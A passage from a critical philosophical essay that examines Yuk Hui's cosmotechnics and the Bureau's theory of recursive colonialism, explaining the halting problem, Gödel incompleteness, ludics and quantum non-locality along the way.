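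The Bureau's members could also argue, though they don't in these texts, that a cosmotechnics can be unjust by itself. Hui mentions the ritual vessels of classical Confucianism as a kind of Qi that helped unite people with the heavens. Under the rules that later writers attributed to the Zhou dynasty, the king could use nine bronze cauldrons, a lord seven and a minister five. The cauldrons fit Hui's definition very well, and they also marked people's rank.

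Hui seems to be right about Dussel, and he thanks the decolonial theorist Walter Mignolo for confirming that technology has no central role in Dussel's theory. But the criticism doesn't fit the Bureau, since Parisi and Terranova were writing about technology long before they took up colonialism. Japan is a harder case for the Bureau, because it adopted Western technology partly to escape colonisation and then built a colonial empire with Japanese people at the top. Hui can explain this by saying that modern technology brought its own way of treating the world, whoever owned it. The Bureau could call it another turn of the colonial loop, but would have to explain why the loop could now continue without white Europeans running it.

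### The charge of cultural essentialism

The idea that every culture has its own cosmotechnics depends on being able to say where one culture ends and the next begins. Terranova uses the example of the Mediterranean to question such boundaries. The word "algorithm" supposedly comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a mathematician of the Arab world, and Chambers traces zero from Indian mathematicians through Arab scholars to Europe. Terranova concludes that there is no pure European cosmotechnics, only tangled lines of descent with no clear origin. She warns that without this correction, Hui's idea could fall back into what da Silva calls cultural difference, which presents human groups as strangers with fixed and irreconcilable morals.

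Computing suits her argument particularly well. When Gottfried Leibniz published his binary arithmetic in 1703, he pointed out that it matched the hexagrams of the *Book of Changes*, the same classic whose commentary defines Qi and Dao. He had devised the arithmetic before he saw the match, but it would still be hard to say which culture should systematise binary numbers as its own.

Alex Taek-Gwang Lee worries about the political risk. In *After Europe, Before the World*, a review of Hui's book *Post-Europe* (2024), Lee recalls the Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzō's claim that "Asia is one" and a 1942 symposium in Japan on "overcoming modernity", as cases where criticism of the West ended up serving Japanese imperialism. Lee does not accuse Hui of this, and credits him with refusing a return to tradition, but he thinks Hui still presents his argument as a meeting between East and West, as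 if each were stable. Lee also asks which laws and economic arrangements would make technodiversity possible, given that companies and states own, patent and finance existing technology.

Hui answered the general charge in 2017, before either critic raised it. He wrote that his project is not one of "substantializing tradition", and distinguished it from the work of traditionalists such as René Guénon and Aleksandr Dugin. He does not refuse modern technology, and he thinks modernisation has changed indigenous ideas of nature so much that people can hardly restore them. In his essay on the non-modern, he rejects the idea of a Chinese or East Asian modernity, partly because it can feed nationalism.

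Hui's answer counters the charge that he treats tradition as unchanging. It doesn't settle the question of borders, because people can keep revising a tradition and still regard it as one nation's property. Pavanini, a sympathetic reader, makes this difficulty clearer by saying that a culture's cosmotechnics defines it as that culture. Hui does not seem to have replied to the Bureau directly, so it is unclear how he would deal with a region like Terranova's Mediterranean.

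### Noise and negpoethics

In the abstract of "Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics", published in *Social Text* in September 2025, Bureau members Dixon-Román and Parisi still think that recursion points towards technodiversity, but say that such diversity may not be enough to escape a capitalist logic of war, extraction and extermination. Their doubt is reasonable, since a company could sell several AI systems, each faithful to a different cosmology, and buy the metals for all of them from the same dangerous mine.

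They turn instead to noise. In engineering, noise is whatever alters a signal on its way to the receiver, and the usual defence is redundancy. Suppose a channel flips each binary digit with probability p, and the sender transmits every digit three times. The receiver takes a majority vote, so 0 1 0 counts as 0. The vote fails only if at least two of the three copies flip:

P(error) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

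With p = 0.1, the chance of error falls from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that better codes can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes, provided the sender transmits below a certain rate.

Dixon-Román and Parisi write that noise "cannot be canceled out" as part of an explicit politics of noise, in keeping with their view of contingency as rebellion. As a statement about messages, this would be misleading, because error-correcting codes can remove nearly all of the effects of noise. In the political sense, noise could include the drivers for a ride-hailing company all logging off at the same moment so that the app detects a shortage and raises fares. The company's forecasters may treat this as an error in the data, even though the drivers are doing it on purpose.

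The article's two new terms are part of this argument. "Technosociogeny" extends the sociogenic principle to technical systems. The abstract uses the noun for the war on dispossessed populations, and the adjective for both their condition and their struggle. This range of meanings is rather broad, but it keeps the harm and the resistance in view together.

"Negpoethics" is short for "negative-political-ethics". It echoes the "techno-poethics" of Parisi's dialogue with da Silva, which she defined mostly by negation, as a practice that is not creative, original or efficient. The abstract does not specify what the new ethics requires. The term most likely means an ethics that starts by refusing Western Man as the measure of humanity, rather than by including other cultures.

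This change frees Dixon-Román and Parisi from the problem of cultural borders, since dispossessed people don't need a common tradition to revolt. But it also gives up a useful source of design ideas in Hui. An engineer could read the long debate over Qi and Dao and try to design a machine based on it. The drivers who log off together show that they reject the company's terms, but they would still have to work out what kind of app they wanted.

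## Whether the limits of computation offer a way out

Drivers who log off together disturb a company's software from outside, but in their 2020 essay Parisi and Dixon-Román hoped to find a way out within computing itself. They argue that computation contains indeterminacy, so a universal order built on it can never be fully closed. Their argument depends on two results from the 1930s, one about which programs stop and the other about what formal systems can prove.

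### The halting problem

A program that counts up from 1 and stops at 10 will halt. One that counts up from 1 and stops when it reaches a negative number will run for ever. The halting problem asks for a single procedure that works out, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. A short argument shows that nobody can write one:

1. Suppose someone has written such a procedure, H. Given a program p and an input x, it always returns the correct answer, "halts" or "runs for ever".
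2. Use H to build another program, D. Given p, D runs H to find out what p does with its own text as input. If H returns "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have returned "runs for ever", which was wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have returned "halts", which was also wrong.
4. So H cannot exist.

The textbook version credits Turing with the halting theorem. His 1936 paper was about machines that print digits without end, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many passages that give him this credit and examines whether they are right. The theorem follows easily from his methods, so the historical question doesn't affect Parisi and Dixon-Román's argument.

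### Why adding axioms never finishes the job

Kurt Gödel had published a related theorem in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the modern form of Gödel's theorem, every consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list leaves some truth of arithmetic unproved.

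The halting problem shows why. Suppose a system of this kind, T, could prove "p never halts" for every program p that never halts. To find out whether a given program halts, we could run it while searching through T's proofs one by one. Eventually, either the program would halt or a proof that it never halts would turn up. That proof would be correct, because if the program did halt, T could also prove that by working through the run step by step, and a consistent system can't prove both. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some program never halts although T can't prove that it doesn't.

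Adding the missing statement as an axiom does not make the system complete. An algorithm can still list the axioms, since there is only one more, and if the larger system is consistent, it has another gap by the same argument. Adding infinitely many axioms makes no difference if an algorithm generates them. Making every truth of arithmetic an axiom would produce a complete system, but no algorithm could list its axioms, so nobody would have a general way to check its proofs.

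Turing studied in 1939 how far one can get by adding axioms in an orderly way. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) gives the start of his sequence, where Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent:

T⁰ = T
Tⁿ⁺¹ = Tⁿ + Con(Tⁿ)

Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so each stage is stronger than the last. Turing then continued into the transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count past all the finite ones. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman used a stronger axiom at each stage, roughly that whatever the system proves is true. Every truth of arithmetic follows from some such sequence, as *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) explains.

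The difficulty is choosing the sequence. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), Feferman used Turing's trick of building the truth of a statement into the description of the stages. Single paths that reach every truth also exist, but they are far too complex for an algorithm to pick out.

### Incomputability as an opening

In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation*, Parisi and Dixon-Román treat these results as a turning point in the history of power. They write that the "break in the universal model of technology" had already happened once nobody could know in advance when particular computations would stop. The system keeps going only by adding a new axiom from outside each time it meets something incomputable, and it goes on dividing what it includes from what it excludes. This closely follows the colonial loop, with the incomputable as the disturbance and the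 new axiom as the adjusted category.

Speculative computation is supposed to break the recursive loop. Data, contexts and rules would change the conditions under which they interact, and knowledge would start from what nobody can measure. Parisi and Dixon-Román give no working example, but one might imagine a household that fits none of the categories in a benefits office's software. A recursive system would add a category, while a speculative one would make the definition of a household open to revision.

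They also hope that "trans-infinite axioms" will flood the universal system and deliver it to its incompleteness, but they don't define the term. If they mean the transfinite axioms of Turing and Feferman, they are wrong about the effect, because adding those axioms along the right path would make the system complete.

In *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable*, Parisi (2015) had already argued that randomness and incomputability are the condition of computation, an idea she took from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin calls a string of digits random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Most strings are random in this sense. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so such programs can produce fewer than one string in a thousand.

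Her 2019 article *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality* also draws on the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a statement is true only once someone has proved it. Parisi concludes that proof takes time and has a "futurity" that its premises don't settle, so a machine's procedures can lead to ends that nobody set for it. She also writes that in algorithmic decisions "the output is always bigger than the input". This is false in general, because a program that checks whether a million-digit number is even can output one word.

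### Undecidable and undetermined

The argument goes wrong, I think it is fair to say, between "incomputable" and "indeterminate".

A program's instructions fix every step it takes, so running it again on the same input gives the same result. The halting theorem is about whether one general method can predict that result. Brouwer's logic helps Parisi a little, because a follower of Brouwer won't assert that a program either halts or doesn't until someone has shown which, but it gives the program's users no freedom to change what the program does.

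Chukhrov, in *The philosophical disability of reason* (2020), complains that Parisi's incomputable is "simply the potential data not yet engaged". This fairly describes how Parisi often uses the word, for output that nobody planned, though Turing and Chaitin meant something else by it. Chukhrov prefers the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, who held that thought depends on other people. Ilyenkov's example was Alexander Suvorov, a deaf and blind psychologist who told students that he saw and heard through his friends and all humankind. On this view, a machine doesn't think just because it produces a lot of unexpected data.

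The theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving whether particular programs halt, even very large numbers of them. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe an online project on Turing machines with five internal states. It aimed to prove that any such machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after 47,176,870 steps will never halt. This required determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The collaborators wrote "deciders", programs that return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, each specialised in one kind of endless behaviour. The deciders couldn't settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs, according to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025).

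The collaborators finished the proof in July 2024 without adding to the accepted axioms of mathematics. They wrote it in Coq, a proof-checking program whose logic derives from Brouwer's. So one of the alternative logics that Parisi recommends already runs on ordinary computers without having changed who owns them.

Incompleteness does limit what can be proved about some programs. Mathematicians have built Turing machines with several hundred states that run for ever if standard set theory is consistent, although set theory can't prove that they do. But software that scores loan applicants normally stops after a limited number of steps. It doesn't need new axioms to keep running, and a software update is not an axiom in Gödel's sense.

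The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi has made a more developed case for contingency within computing. In *Machines That Create*, Fazi (2024) returns to the argument of the book *Contingent Computation* that computation can create something new. In *Technics and Contingency*, Díaz Alva (2024) calls this kind of view the "internality thesis" and contrasts it with the "externality thesis", which places contingency only outside the machine. Hansen (2024), in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself*, responds by denying that computation exists in itself.

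This disagreement has political consequences. If contingency belongs to computation as such, a police database has as much of it as a protesters' network, so it can't give either an advantage. If it depends on what surrounds the machine, people have to create any opening themselves.

Turing uses "universal" more narrowly than Parisi and Dixon-Román do. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine and reproduce its behaviour. Turing's thesis was that the numbers his machines can compute "include all numbers which could naturally be regarded as computable". Turrini quotes this phrase in *Abitare l'incomputabile* and notes that Turing's early work did not imply that a machine could reproduce the mind. It implies even less about whose picture of the human should prevail. A universal machine can run programs based on classical logic, Brouwer's logic or many others,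 so it is quite well suited to the "multi-logics" that Parisi and Dixon-Román want to replace it with.

### Ludics

They name ludics as the alternative, which the French logician Jean-Yves Girard set out in "Locus Solum" (2001). Logicians usually separate syntax, the rules for writing proofs, from semantics, which uses a model outside the proof to determine whether statements are true or false. Girard drops the outside model and derives meaning from how proofs interact.

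His basic objects are designs. *Study of Behaviours via Visitable Paths* (2014) explains that a design is an abstract version of a proof that keeps only what matters for interaction. *Ludics and its Applications to natural Language Semantics* (2009) compares a design to a player's strategy in a game. Designs meet at loci, or addresses, which are finite sequences of whole numbers (*Type Theory in Ludics*, 2014). A positive action is a move at an address, and it opens further addresses beneath it. A negative action is a readiness to receive such a move. The daimon is a special action that ends the play.

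Imagine that Ada and Ben each follow a design. Call the starting address ξ, and write ξ1 for address 1 beneath it:

Ada: (+, ξ, {1}), then (−, ξ1, {0}), then the daimon
Ben: (−, ξ, {1}), then (+, ξ1, {0})

Ada moves at ξ and opens ξ1. Ben's design contains the matching negative action, so he moves at ξ1 and opens ξ10. Ada's design contains the match for that too, and her next action is the daimon, so the play ends properly. Logicians call two designs that do this orthogonal. If Ada had opened address 2 instead, Ben's design would have had no matching action and the interaction would have failed. We could read the successful play as a question in a shop, an answer and a "thank you", but only the addresses matter.

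Something like a formula can be recovered from a set of designs by collecting every counter-design orthogonal to all of them, then every design orthogonal to all of those counter-designs. If the result is the original set, Girard calls it a behaviour. The daimon is useful here because it counts as a "paraproof". *Introduction to linear logic and ludics, part II* describes it as assuming a statement without even starting to prove it. The daimon therefore gives a proof of a true statement an opponent to interact with, although no real proof of the opposite exists.

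Parisi and Dixon-Román see ludics as a way for rules and meanings to form through action, without one universal language. In *Interactive Computation and Artificial Epistemologies* (2021), Parisi presents ludics as "one possible example" of how to overturn sociogenic programming. Fazi's *Introduction* (2021) to the journal section containing that article summarises the idea by describing algorithms as acts that can intervene in how knowledge gets its signs and meanings.

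### Whether interaction computes more

Ludics does not make anything newly computable. *Incarnation in Ludics and maximal cliques of paths* (2013) notes that the interaction of designs can be read as normalisation in the lambda calculus. The lambda calculus is a notation that Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, and normalisation means simplifying its expressions step by step. Turing proved that the lambda calculus computes exactly the same functions as his machines. Girard also allows infinite designs that no program could write out, but whoever uses one has supplied the incomputable part at the start.

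In the 1990s, the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that interactive systems are more powerful than Turing machines. *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* contrasts the closed systems of the punch-card era, which turned a finite input into a finite output, with systems that keep running and respond to feedback. Parisi draws the same contrast in her 2019 article, and it seems to be much of what she means by "post-Turing".

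Prasse and Rittgen replied that Wegner's machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions", a passage Ammon quotes in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009). "Recursive" here has yet another meaning, "computable". *Practical intractability* (2012) usefully distinguishes between describing interactive processes better and computing more. It also points out that Turing had already provided a framework for interaction in his oracle machine, which can consult an outside source.

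A program that records coin tosses forever will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could generate alone, but the novelty comes from the coins. Interaction can therefore take a system beyond what it could compute alone, by adding something from outside. This may be the more useful result for a political theory, because it directs attention to who supplies the input and what the system's owner lets that input change.

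### Difference without separability

Parisi and Dixon-Román connect ludics to Ferreira da Silva's idea of difference without separability. *On Difference Without Separability* starts with Europe's response to refugees from the Middle East and Africa. Talk of cultural difference presented them as dangerous strangers, which helped justify walls and deportations.

Da Silva traces such talk to three assumptions in modern philosophy. Separability is the view that the social world is a whole made of separate parts, which stand at different distances from a white European standard. Determinacy is the belief that the mind can determine the nature of things with its own formal concepts. Sequentiality, which da Silva finds in Hegel, is the view that history is a single line of development with Europe at its head. The anthropologist Franz Boas replaced biological explanations of human difference with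 cultural ones, but in da Silva's view he still divided people into separate groups.

Da Silva's alternative is a world in which each thing is an expression of everything else. People would still differ, but nobody would treat them as separate units to rank. The idea comes partly from Leibniz and partly from quantum non-locality.

A two-player game shows what is strange about non-locality. The players sit in separate rooms, and each receives a random 0 or 1 and replies with a 0 or 1. They win if their replies match, unless both received 1, in which case their replies must differ. Without entanglement, they can win at most 75 per cent of the time on average, whatever they plan beforehand. If they share pairs of entangled particles and base their replies on measurements of them, they can win about 85 per cent of the time. Experiments inspired by the physicist John Bell's work of 1964 have confirmed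 correlations of this kind. The players still can't use them to send each other messages, because each player's own results look random.

Da Silva proposes to use non-locality as a "poetical descriptor", not as another scientific model of society. But in the same essay she asks why we shouldn't assume that humans are entangled with everything else "at the subatomic level". Physics gives little support to this literal version. The more strongly two particles are entangled with each other, the less either can be entangled with a third. In anything as large and warm as a human body, contact with the surroundings quickly makes entanglement undetectable in practice. Even if everything were entangled, that would be equally true of a refugee and the officer who turns the refugee away, so we couldn't infer from it how either should act.

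Parisi and Dixon-Román find the same three assumptions in conventional computing, and propose ludics and an undeveloped "quantum-technics" as a way past them. The comparison with da Silva works in one important respect, because a design in ludics gets its meaning from other designs without being measured against an outside model, much as da Silva wants people to differ without being measured against a European standard.

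In other respects ludics is a poor fit. Its actions come in alternating sequences, and two given designs interact in the same way every time. Girard even proved that for any two different designs, there is a counter-design orthogonal to only one of them (the "separation theorem"). Parisi and Dixon-Román are right that loci aren't points in space-time, but each locus is a string of whole numbers, which is as discrete as anything else in computing.

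### The slave-machine and techno-poethics

In her 2021 dialogue with da Silva, Parisi makes more directly political use of the incomputable. She rejects two common views of technology. One is that a "master algorithm" now rules through surveillance, turning every input into the same output and imposing old categories of race and gender. The other is that activists can turn platforms into tools of resistance, such as by using automation to replace working time with time for care. Her examples of the second view include Terranova's work and the xenofeminist project of using technology for feminist ends.

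Parisi objects that both views preserve the relation of master and slave. People who fear the master algorithm imagine a servant that has taken over, and people who want to retool it imagine a servant with a better master. Parisi connects this to Prometheus, who gave humanity fire in Greek myth. In her reading, the myth presents Man as creating his own freedom while a mindless instrument does the work. She also quotes the poet Audre Lorde's warning that the tools of a racist patriarchy allow only the narrowest change. This is a good reason to examine what a borrowed tool was built to do. But delivery riders can improve their pay by setting up their own app, and they don't have to accept the Promethean view of technology to do it.

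Techno-poethics would start from the slave-machine's know-how and draw on constructivism, interactive languages and other unorthodox logics. Parisi calls for "the running of incomputable techno-poethics in machine thinking". Taken literally, this is impossible, because no machine can run a procedure for something incomputable. She probably means machine reasoning that escapes the purposes of the machine's owner, which is different and much more ordinary.

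Parisi takes the argument further in *Recursive philosophy and negative machines* (2022), where she considers the fear that cybernetics has replaced philosophy and the opposite claim that philosophy and automation together can challenge colonial reason. She thinks critics must also examine "philosophical decision", the French thinker François Laruelle's term for the act by which philosophy sets itself up as judge of what is real.

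Parisi argues that this act treats the medium of thought as a slave-machine. She illustrates this with the film *Get Out*, in which surgeons put white people's brains into the bodies of Black people, who remain conscious but powerless inside. She wants both philosophy and automation to change their axioms and make room for what she calls "machine propositions". Her argument does not depend on a theorem about halting, because it concerns how philosophers value the means by which they think.

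In Parisi and Ferreira da Silva, da Silva replies sympathetically to Parisi but warns that critics who replace one set of oppositions with another may find that modern thought can easily map the new set onto the old. Reversing the ranking of creation over technique is therefore not enough, and the "hack" has to be an unrelenting attack.

The warning applies to the Bureau's own vocabulary, which sets the incomputable against the computable and speculation against recursion. A theory that links the oppressed with whatever escapes calculation could easily place them outside reason again, even though the link is meant as praise.

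The dialogue uses mathematical notation loosely. Da Silva writes a singular existent as 1 + ∞ − ∞. In calculus, ∞ − ∞ has no fixed value, which suits an argument about openness. But da Silva also writes 1(+) + 1(–) = 2 to add someone who possesses to someone who doesn't, and offers this as a way to see a double without a duality. Parisi takes the same equation as "the recursive function of anti-blackness", something for Black feminist thought to thwart. The symbols themselves give no reason to prefer either interpretation.

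### Theorems as resources

The best defence of this borrowing from mathematics is that Parisi, Dixon-Román and da Silva use the results as resources for thought rather than as premises of a proof. Da Silva's phrase "poetical descriptors" supports this reading, as does the 2020 essay's description of its method as a "heretic study" and a "computational fabulation". Philosophers have often taken ideas from mathematics without claiming to extend it. The halting theorem also has a direct critical use, because it refutes the idea that a master algorithm could settle every mathematical question.

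However, a reader who accepts this defence can't also treat the theorems as evidence that the colonial order can be broken, as Parisi and Dixon-Román's argument sometimes requires. They write that machines exposed the incompleteness of logic, which "in turn precipitated the apocalyptic end of Man". This claim about historical causes would need historical evidence. Parisi and Morgan (2021), in *What Is (Machine) Philosophy?*, also promise to go into the specific logic of the computational medium, so it is reasonable to check whether they get that logic right.

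As a metaphor, incompleteness can still suggest questions about a system, such as who can challenge its categories and what happens when they do. The benefits office could reconsider its definition of a household as soon as its managers let claimants contest it, and this wouldn't require an incomputable function.
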